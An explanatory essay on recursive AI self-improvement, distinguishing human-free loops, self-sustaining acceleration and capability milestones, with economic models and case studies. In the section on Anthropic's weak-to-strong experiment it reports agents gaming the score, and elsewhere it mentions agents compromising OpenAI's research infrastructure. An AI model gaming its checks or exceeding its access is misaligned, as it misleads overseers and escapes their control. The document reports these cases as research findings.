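# What "self-sustaining" AI self-improvement means: feedback above one and capability milestones

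## How AI research feeds on its own results

Recursive self-improvement is the process of AI systems helping to make more capable AI systems. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the present name in the 2000s. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term has since been used inconsistently. Some writers apply it to any technology that helps to improve itself, while others require full automation or an acceleration.

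AI self-improvement, in the broadest sense, is already under way. Leading AI companies use their own models for much of their programming and a growing share of their experiments. Whether this process can sustain itself is harder to determine, and depends on which inputs AI research needs and how much of its output becomes input to further research.

### The development cycle

A cycle starts with a question, such as whether a different mix of training text would make a model better at mathematics. Researchers usually test the idea on small models first, because a full-sized training run is too expensive for an untested idea, and then apply what works to larger ones. They train the new model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks, and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that scores well. *Measuring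 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills that models acquire at this second stage. The company then evaluates the model and deploys it to users, including its own researchers, who use it to work on the next model.

AI entered this cycle through programming. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and tools in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Claude also runs experiments once someone has set the goal. In one regular test, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Claude's average speedup was about three times in May 2025 and about 52 times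 in April 2026. People still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

Those are a company's figures about its own product. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping.

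### What the research consumes

Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Computing power has grown at least as fast, and the companies use it for several purposes.

Experiments take the largest share. Of the computing power that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, about 90% went to experiments and other training that never fed directly into a public product, and only 10% to final training runs. Companies spend so much on experiments because small tests can mislead. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), cites Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in the field.)

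Running the AI workers, which engineers call inference, also takes computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. The companies have published almost nothing about what this costs. Final training runs use the rest of the computing power and have grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

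All these uses share the same stock of chips, so a chip running an AI programmer cannot at the same time run the experiment the programmer has proposed. The stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year.

Economists often combine researchers, AI workers and computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. Data is a somewhat separate input that shapes the finished model directly. It includes web text, text generated by other models and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it.

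### Algorithmic efficiency

Much of this research improves algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the training computation needed for a given level of ability falls. Suppose that training a model to pass a certain exam takes 900 units of computation. If 300 units are enough a year later, efficiency has tripled, and after a second such year 100 units are enough. A company can also use the gain to train a more capable model. If it keeps using 900 units, after two years it gets a model that would have required 8,100 units with the old methods. Researchers call the 8,100 units effective compute.

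According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year.

For modern models the rate is much less certain. The standard estimate, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, is that pretraining efficiency triples each year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 times. A 2025 follow-up gave six times a year, with a range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes the training that follows pretraining, and gives 16 to 60 times. For the whole process, Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI article is ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. Over three years, training would become 27 times more efficient at three times a year and a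 thousand times more efficient at ten times a year.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Pretraining estimates leave out reinforcement learning, which has recently produced large gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining but had general capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. "Catch-up" estimates measure how little computation a developer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached, and that developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. This saves a lot of computation but doesn't show how to build anything better than the larger model. The rest of the disagreement comes from a lack of data, since companies rarely disclose how much computation a model took.

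Algorithms may also deserve less of the credit than the name suggests. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public methods and datasets from successive years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under a doubling each year. Patel and Han caution that large models may gain less from careful data selection, and that design work has mattered mainly by making very large training runs possible.

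In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. They concluded that much of the gap came from methods that help more as training runs grow. They extended this result to training runs about 100,000 times larger than their largest experiments, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But if the finding is even roughly right, some of the efficiency gain credited to research came from using more computing power, and efficiency would rise more slowly at a company whose computing power had stopped growing.

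All these estimates may already be out of date. In November 2026 OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). From that record, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The pseudonymous forum user gw offers a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once (2026, *gw's Shortform*). Bigger training runs reduce loss, as do better methods, so the sevenfold figure can't be converted into a rate of efficiency growth.

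### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To measure how much more capable a gain in efficiency makes a model, researchers need a scale of ability. A single benchmark, or standard test, works poorly because models go from failing it to scoring near 100% within a couple of years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method also used in educational testing, to estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together. Two models can therefore have comparable scores even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

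On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 159 to 166. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then. Among non-reasoning models, it rose by 6 points a year.

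The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores with the compute that went into each model and found a slope of about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Ten times the compute therefore goes with about 15 more points, and three times with about 7. If efficiency counts the same as compute, tripling it is also worth about 7 points, or half of the recent yearly rise. Gundlach and colleagues' work on scale gives reason to doubt that efficiency and compute are fully interchangeable.

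Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, mostly from internal tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

### Why each gain costs more

Economists describe such links with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent. If one percent more researchers make 0.5 percent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes. If one percent more discoveries then raised a model's ability by 0.4 percent, one percent more researchers would raise it by 0.2 percent.

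In most fields, keeping up the same rate of progress takes more and more research. The economist Charles Jones put this into a simple equation in 1995, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to software:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of technology, such as algorithmic efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much adding effort at one time helps; it falls below one when, for example, extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find. If both exponents equal one, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces, so effort must double to keep the growth rate constant.

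One reason is that if software already gets half of the theoretical maximum out of a chip, it can be made at most twice as fast. Another is that people tend to pick the easy improvements first.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, including Jones, measured the effect in 2020 in fields from agriculture to semiconductors and found that steady growth had required ever more research. For the US economy as a whole, they put the ratio of λ to β, known as the return to research, at about 0.32. At that value, doubling productivity takes roughly nine times as much research effort. The return appears to be higher in software, but AI's rapid progress has also come while research effort was growing, with staff and computing power multiplying every year.

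Better AI has the opposite effect, because it adds to the research effort. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which a higher ECI score brings more research labour, which increases total research effort, which raises the score again. Any of these steps can be weak. For example, extra AI programmers add little if they spend their time waiting for experiments to finish.

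Suppose that efficiency has doubled and that the better models increase research effort by 50%. If the next doubling takes twice as much work as the last one, it will take about a third longer, so progress slows even though AI is contributing more. If it takes only 20% more work than the last one, it will take about four-fifths as long, and the doubling after that will be faster again as long as those proportions hold.

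## Deciding which of three claims is being made

Progress can speed up with people still doing part of the research, and before any AI system matches a human researcher. Someone who calls AI's self-improvement "self-sustaining" may nevertheless mean that people are no longer needed, or that AI has reached a certain level of ability. So the first step in judging the claim is to ask which of three things it asserts:

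- A human-free loop: AI does every step of the research cycle, including choosing the problems and judging the results.
- Self-sustaining acceleration: progress keeps speeding up even though outside inputs, such as staff and computing power, have stopped growing.
- A capability milestone: AI has reached a named level of ability, such as that of an automated researcher, at which the speaker expects self-improvement to take off.

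Each claim needs its own evidence. Whether the loop runs without humans depends on who does each part of the work. Growth rates show whether progress is accelerating, and tests of ability show whether a system has reached a milestone.

Public debate in 2026 often mixed the three claims. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread on social media after Anthropic reported how much of its code Claude writes. Anthropic itself reserves the phrase for full automation. OpenAI wrote that it also saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement. Many observers objected that engineers still organise, direct and evaluate what the coding agents do, which is an argument against a human-free loop. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, objected that data and computing power are bottlenecks, which is an argument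 against acceleration. Either objection could be right without the other, and both are compatible with Anthropic's figures.

### Good's inference

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) makes all three claims. Good described a capability milestone, a machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. He argued that better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion, which is an extreme acceleration. He also called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", which implies a loop that can do without people. Good treated the milestone as enough to bring about the other two.

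A machine that can design a better machine doesn't have to start an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than its designer, but even if the series never ended, no machine in it would be more than about 21% better than the first.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the missing premise, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. It holds that a given increase in intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the more intelligent system can design. Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't specify how long each design takes. If every machine is 10% better than the last but takes twice as long to design, progress slows down.

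Cunningham and colleagues make the same criticism of Good in economic terms. An explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if some input that AI can't replace holds up the work. They therefore define separately the things that Good ran together:

- "R&D automatability" means that AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, and at the same cost.
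- "Self-sustaining acceleration" means that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs.
- An "intelligence explosion" means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

Automatability is a capability milestone and does not imply a human-free loop. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company might still employ people for research that AI could do, because it adopts the technology slowly or because regulation requires human involvement.

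### The chain reaction

The threshold at one comes from a comparison with nuclear fission. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) used the comparison to explain how a smooth change in a cause can have an abrupt effect. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile, and others split more uranium atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that split another. If k is 0.5, 1,000 splits lead to 500, then 250, and the reaction fades. If k is 2, they lead to 2,000, then 4,000.

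Adding bricks raised k because a neutron then met more uranium on its way out. Fermi had calculated that k would reach one between the 56th and 57th layers. With layer 57 in place, the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in small steps. After each step but the last, the radiation rose and then levelled off. Before the last step, Fermi announced, "Now it will become self-sustaining. The trace will climb and continue to climb." The radiation doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The value of k was 1.0006, and the reaction would not have sustained itself at 0.9994.

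For AI, the corresponding question is whether each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of the same size. The acceleration claim comes from this comparison, which applies whether or not people take part and however capable the AI is, as long as improvements multiply.

Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that the comparison was a simple starting point, not an argument by analogy. The earlier post had called it inexact because nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. Each improvement is a new invention, while uranium atoms all split in much the same way. Fermi could also calculate k in advance from known physics, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of how improvements produce other improvements.

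The pile also shows that k alone does not determine speed. About 0.6% of the neutrons appeared late, when fragments of the split atoms decayed. Without them, k was 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow without waiting for the late neutrons. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. The matching delay in AI research is the time needed to find an improvement, build it into a model and use that model to work on the next improvement. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this delay "generation time".

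### Why research continues below one

The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction fails when feedback is below one. An atom absorbs the neutron that splits it, so the reaction lasts only while new neutrons replace the old ones. Knowledge isn't used up in this way, so a training method that made models twice as efficient last year still does this year, even if nobody has found anything since.

The research counterpart of k is loop strength, which combines how quickly ideas get harder to find with how much research effort better AI adds. The two quantities share a threshold at one but behave differently on either side of it:

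| Value | Neutrons in a pile | Algorithmic efficiency, with outside inputs constant |
|---|---|---|
| Below one | Their number falls towards zero | Keeps rising, but its growth rate falls |
| Exactly one | Their number stays the same | Grows at a constant rate |
| Above one | Their number grows at a constant rate | Grows at a rising rate |

The reaction in Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes, behaving like research with a loop strength of exactly one. Physicists call such a reaction self-sustaining, but economists would not call it a self-sustaining acceleration, because the doubling time never got shorter.

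Efficiency can still grow substantially when feedback is below one. Forethought describes how it grows at different strengths of feedback. If yearly gains stay the same size as models become more efficient, efficiency rises in a straight line. If a fourfold rise in efficiency doubles the yearly gains, efficiency grows with the square of time, so ten times as many years bring a hundred times the efficiency. Even if every doubling of efficiency halves the yearly gains, efficiency still grows with the square root of time. In all three cases, efficiency keeps rising unless the technology reaches some limit.

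This undermines a view that Yudkowsky held in December 2008. According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, if you turn a process that can improve other processes on itself, you should "either see it flatline, or FOOM", where "foom" is slang for a sudden take-off. That leaves out the wide range of outcomes in which progress continues without exploding. The word "fizzle" causes similar confusion because it has two meanings. In Yudkowsky's 2013 version, an AI gains so little from reinvesting its improvements that its ability quickly reaches a ceiling. Epoch AI, which takes the word from researcher Ajeya Cotra, uses it for progress that gradually slows.

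Feedback below one can also greatly amplify an outside supply. Uranium atoms occasionally split by themselves and release neutrons. At a k of 0.9, each of these neutrons starts a chain that averages ten neutrons, including the first, before it dies out. At 0.99 the average is a hundred. This is why the radiation in Chicago rose and then levelled off each time the team moved the rod. AI could likewise multiply what a fixed group of researchers achieves without any self-sustaining acceleration. Forethought considers a case where AI makes research ten times faster but leaves the shape of the growth curve unchanged. Society would then have to absorb a decade of progress every year, which Forethought regards as dangerous in itself.

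### Bostrom's crossover

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the "crossover" as the point beyond which a system's "further improvement is mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by people's work on it (quoted in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book). Bostrom expected a strong feedback loop to start there.

The crossover is a milestone in the share of work that AI does. It does not require a loop without humans, because "mainly" leaves room for people. The share depends on what one counts. Claude writes well over half of Anthropic's new code but does not choose most of its research problems.

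Whether progress accelerates after the crossover depends on how difficult further improvement becomes. The speed of progress doesn't change abruptly as AI's share of the work goes from 49% to 51%. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which intelligence rises equals the effort going into improvement divided by the difficulty of improving. Suppose the system does all the work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. If the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty doubles whenever intelligence doubles, intelligence rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls.

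### Four cases

An example with invented numbers shows how some of the claims can be true while others are false. Four companies each have a fixed stock of chips and a staff that never grows, and each takes 12 months to double its algorithmic efficiency for the first time. As before, dividing the increase in work by the increase in effort shows how much longer or shorter the next doubling will be.

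| Company | Effort after each doubling | Work for the next doubling | Length of successive doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people, falling growth | 2 times | 2.5 times | 12, 15, 19, 23 |
| People present, accelerating | 1.6 times | 1.4 times | 12, 10.5, 9.2, 8.0 |
| Milestone only | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 12, 18, 27, 41 |
| All three together | 2 times | 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |

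At the company without people, AI chooses the problems, runs the experiments and judges the results. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, but the next doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last. After ten years its models are about 49 times more efficient, compared with about a thousand times if each doubling had taken a year. The loop sustains itself in the sense that nobody has to intervene, but its growth rate falls throughout.

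At the company where people and AI work together, the people still decide what to investigate, and research would stop if they left. But progress is accelerating, and the number of people doesn't need to grow for it to do so, which is all that Cunningham and colleagues' definition of a self-sustaining acceleration requires. The acceleration might not last, because as the AI gets faster, a larger share of research time is spent waiting for people's decisions, and each doubling of efficiency adds less to the total effort.

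The company with only a milestone has an AI that matches its human researchers and passes the automatability test. But the AI costs as much as a human researcher, and a regulator requires people to approve every experiment, so the company keeps its staff and gains little from its better models. It could truthfully announce an automated researcher, even though people are still essential and each doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

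Good's scenario matches the company where all three claims hold. That company's AI has passed the milestone, no people take part, and each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If that pattern never changed, any number of doublings would fit into 48 months.

### Acceleration without an explosion

Under Cunningham and colleagues' definition, an infinite number of doublings in four years counts as an intelligence explosion. Good and Yudkowsky used the term more loosely, for machines that far surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky also distinguished it from a general economic speed-up. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, had modelled an economy run by software copies of human minds. That economy might double in size within months, although none of its workers was more intelligent than a person.

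On the strict definition, an explosion requires much more than acceleration. Forethought describes an AI system whose ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the system is 67 times as able after ten months as it was at the start. Its ability is still finite in every month, even though the growth rate never stops rising.

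Generation time is a further obstacle to an explosion in the strict sense, which requires rounds of improvement that get shorter without limit. If a round can never take less than a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so ability can't reach infinity. At the company where all three claims hold, the 21st doubling would take little more than a day, which is hard to reconcile with training runs that last for months.

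Forethought doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. It considers a path with several phases more plausible. At first, ability grows at the steady rate human researchers can achieve. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds of improvement get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get shorter, growth settles at a high but constant rate, and finally it levels off. Progress on this path accelerates only while the rounds are getting shorter. Someone who observed that phase could correctly report an acceleration and still be wrong to predict an explosion.

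### What to ask about a claim

AI can feed back into its own development in several ways, so it matters which loop a claim is about. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes better software, better chip technology and the production of more chips. It estimates that software could yield roughly four advances as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, chip technology roughly two more, and chip production another two to five, if ability keeps rising with effective compute as it recently has. The loops also run at different speeds. Rewriting the program that gives a model its tools and instructions can take seconds, better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. There is also a financial loop, in which better models bring in money that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this already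 happens within AI companies.

Which inputs must stay fixed depends on which loop the claim is about. A claim about software requires fixed staff and chips, because otherwise an acceleration might only show that the company had started buying chips faster. For a claim about the financial loop, growth in chips bought with revenue from the company's models counts towards the result, because those purchases are part of the loop. A claim about acceleration requires the number of researchers to stay constant, whereas a claim about a human-free loop requires that there are none.

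A claim should also specify how long the effect will last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Repeatedly halving the computation that process uses reduces the total from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then about 56, but never below 50. Progress on that process might accelerate the whole time, while training as a whole becomes at most twice as efficient. Forethought adds that growth over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an eventual explosion, because that also depends on what happens afterwards. Evidence from the past year can support a claim about the next few doublings much better than one about the distant future.

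Finally, one has to ask what is progressing and how it is measured. Algorithmic efficiency can accelerate while the abilities that matter to most of the economy do not. Cunningham and colleagues think this is plausible because AI improves fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of programming and mathematics. An AI system that goes from one failure in 100 tasks to one in 1,000, and then to one in 10,000, improves tenfold each time if one counts the tasks between failures. Its success rate goes from 99% to 99.9% and then to 99.99%, so the second improvement in that rate is much smaller than the first. If the system stopped failing altogether, the number of tasks between failures would become infinite, but it would only have become perfectly reliable at the tasks in the test.

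A claim precise enough to check might be that a company, with its current staff and chips, will complete each of the next three doublings of its training efficiency faster than the one before.

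## Checking whether the loop runs without people

In Anthropic's June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They wrote that AI had not reached this point and might never do so.

A month earlier, in *Automating AI Research* (2026), company co-founder Clark had put the chance of AI research without human involvement at 30% for 2027 and at least 60% by the end of 2028. Clark expected a demonstration with a smaller model within a year or two. If 2028 ends without full automation, Clark would conclude that current methods have a fundamental flaw that only human invention can fix.

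Clark worded the forecast in several ways, and each sets a different condition to check. The start of the article describes research with no human involvement, but requires only a system that "could plausibly" build its successor alone. Near the end, a leading model has to be able to train its successor, but the article doesn't specify who designs it. Only the wording from an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* requires the successor to be better. There, Clark described telling a system to make a better version of itself and having it do so alone.

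A company could satisfy one version and fail another if, for example, its model trained a successor without help but followed a design that people had supplied. Clark also doesn't specify how many generations the process has to last, though a system has not started a loop if it builds one successor that can't build another.

### Whether people are needed, present or only approving

One can test whether a step needs people by taking them out and seeing whether the results get worse. Whether a company actually uses people in that step is a separate question, which one can check in the company's records.

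Whether a company keeps people in the loop does not show whether its AI needs their help. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, advocate building AI that does research together with people, which they consider safer and easier to achieve than AI that improves itself alone. A company that took this advice would keep its researchers even if its AI could do the research without them. Another company might leave its agents unattended to save money, even if researchers would get better results from the same chips.

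When people only approve what AI proposes, how much they contribute depends on what they reject. If agents propose 100 changes to a training method and an engineer accepts them all after a glance, the same changes would have gone in without the engineer. But if the engineer rejects 60 that would have made the model worse, the engineer is doing part of the research. A company that says its staff only approve changes should therefore also report how often they reject them.

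A veto can also serve safety without improving the research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. In summer 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, after agents compromised its research infrastructure. People could keep that power even if the loop no longer needed them for the research itself.

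Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and distinguished three grades of loop closure, according to who checks an improvement:

- Human in the loop: a person reviews each change.
- Human on the loop: an automatic signal, such as a test suite, evaluates the changes, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment.
- Closed loop: the system produces, checks and applies its own improvements without human review.

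Nearly all the papers describe middle-grade loops. The survey could cover only published work, so it may miss the most advanced loops, which run inside companies. The grades also don't depend on who set the goal, so a loop can count as closed even if people chose the problem and wrote the test that the system uses to check itself.

### The steps to go through

A claim that AI "does the research" is easier to check when the research is divided into tasks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a list of more than 60 tasks in AI research, compiled by Joe Kwon, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho. OpenAI used the list to classify what its researchers' coding agents write. All categories of work grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the agents' output. That fraction may understate the agents' influence, since a decision about what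 to study takes far fewer words than the program that carries it out. Over six months, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

For judging whether a loop is free of people, six steps cover most of what matters:

1. Choosing the problem and deciding how much computing power it gets.
2. Writing the scoring rule, including the test data.
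3. Proposing approaches.
4. Building and running the experiments.
5. Judging the results, which includes noticing when a good score is misleading.
6. Deciding what enters the next model.

The scoring rule is easy to overlook because people often write it before the AI starts work. With the rule in place, agents can run thousands of experiments without anyone judging the results. More than two-thirds of the self-improvement systems surveyed in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) rely on a target that a machine can check. Such a system can run unattended for weeks and still depend on people to define what counts as better.

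### The April 2026 experiment

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents took over much of a research project on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. This problem is a proxy for people supervising AI more capable than they are.

The strong model learns from training examples that the teacher has labeled with some mistakes. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% right after learning from correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap.

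Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. The copies proposed their own hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared findings on a forum.

The two percentages reflect unequal effort. The agents put in more hours, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) says the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. With enough attempts, some methods will do well on a particular test by luck.

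People did the first two steps on the list. They picked this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, which most AI safety problems lack. They chose the models, assembled the data and defined the score.

The researchers also had a small part in proposing approaches. They gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight the training gives to different examples. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times the human result, or roughly two-thirds of the gap. Removing the hints directly tested whether this step needed people, and a few words from them made a large difference. But the agents did worse when people prescribed a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing than when left to organise their own work.

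People also had to judge the results, because the agents cheated. On a mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and bypassed the teacher. Other agents worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, but they found and disqualified the entries, some of which would otherwise have looked like progress.

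The methods transferred unevenly. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming. Another worked on mathematics but made programming worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They had tried only one simple way of asking the model for its preferences, and they suspect that the signal they got was too weak.

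A follow-up in August 2026 had better results on this point. Anthropic asked Claude to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, and Claude's methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had practised on. Claude Sonnet 5 also trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Within 60 hours, this training closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. AI had also taken over some of the checking, with a monitoring agent reading every proposed method before it ran, but people still chose the problems and the benchmarks.

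### An agent that rewrites its own code

An AI research agent consists of a model and the code around it, which controls what the model reads and which idea it pursues next. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built AIDE², which rewrites this code but leaves the model unchanged. In its inner loop, an agent tries to improve programs on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget. In its outer loop, another agent reads the inner agent's code and scores, and proposes a rewrite. If the rewritten agent scores higher on held-back data, the next rewrite starts from that version.

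During an eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The inner agent's average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that engineers at Weco AI, the company behind the study, had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks. One of these involved weather forecasting, which was not among the tasks used to select rewrites.

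The original agent always refined its best attempt so far. The final, improved agent switched between several strategies and gave the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which left more of the budget for new attempts.

People chose the tasks and wrote both the scoring rule and the rule for keeping a rewrite. More importantly, the engineers' agent ran the outer loop throughout those eight days and stayed the same while the code it was rewriting got better.

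*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) automated work on a model itself. The system, at Amazon, improved the reasoning of a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds lasting several weeks. Nobody intervened between the initial set-up and the final entry in a contest run by the chip company NVIDIA. The model scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of about 4,000.

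Midway through, the system found that some changes raised its internal score to record levels without improving the contest score. It stopped pursuing the internal score and looked for changes that might lower it but help in the contest. This was a real judgement about evidence, but it depended on the outside standard the contest supplied. Each round also restarted from the same original model, so only advice about what to try carried over.

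| Step | Wen and colleagues | Srikanth and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | People | People |
| Writing the scoring rule | People | People | People |
| Proposing approaches | AI, with hints from people | AI | AI |
| Building and running experiments | AI | AI | AI |
| Judging the results | AI, with people removing cheats | A fixed rule written by people | AI, under rules written by people |
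| Deciding what enters the next version | People | The same fixed rule, for code only | Nothing enters; each round restarts from the original model |

### The dispute over research judgement

In all three projects people chose the problem, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. In March 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that models will become central to their own development, but that friction will use up much of the gain. Lambert expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve, for three reasons:

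- AI is good at improving one measure at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in a single model.
- Extra agents add less and less. Similar models have similar ideas, and few people could come up with 300 or 400 tasks a day for them.
- People will continue to decide who gets computing power, because companies are unlikely to set aside billions of dollars' worth of it for AI to use alone.

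These reasons support different claims. People are needed if AI can't balance many measures at once, but if managers keep control of the chips, people will be present whether or not they are needed. Diminishing returns to extra agents would slow progress even in a loop without people. The April experiment supports Lambert's point about similar ideas, since agents without hints soon converged, but it took very little human effort to make their ideas more varied again.

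In its June essay, Anthropic responds to the objection that choosing problems matters most, though it doesn't name Lambert. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Clark calls this "meat and potatoes" engineering, and Claude is good at it. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher will be able to direct far more work, and the acceleration will compound.

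This may be right as an argument for acceleration, although the tasks left to people could eventually limit the whole process. It does not show that the loop can run without people, because people still choose the directions. Clark does not expect full automation by 2027, citing the need for creative, unorthodox ideas.

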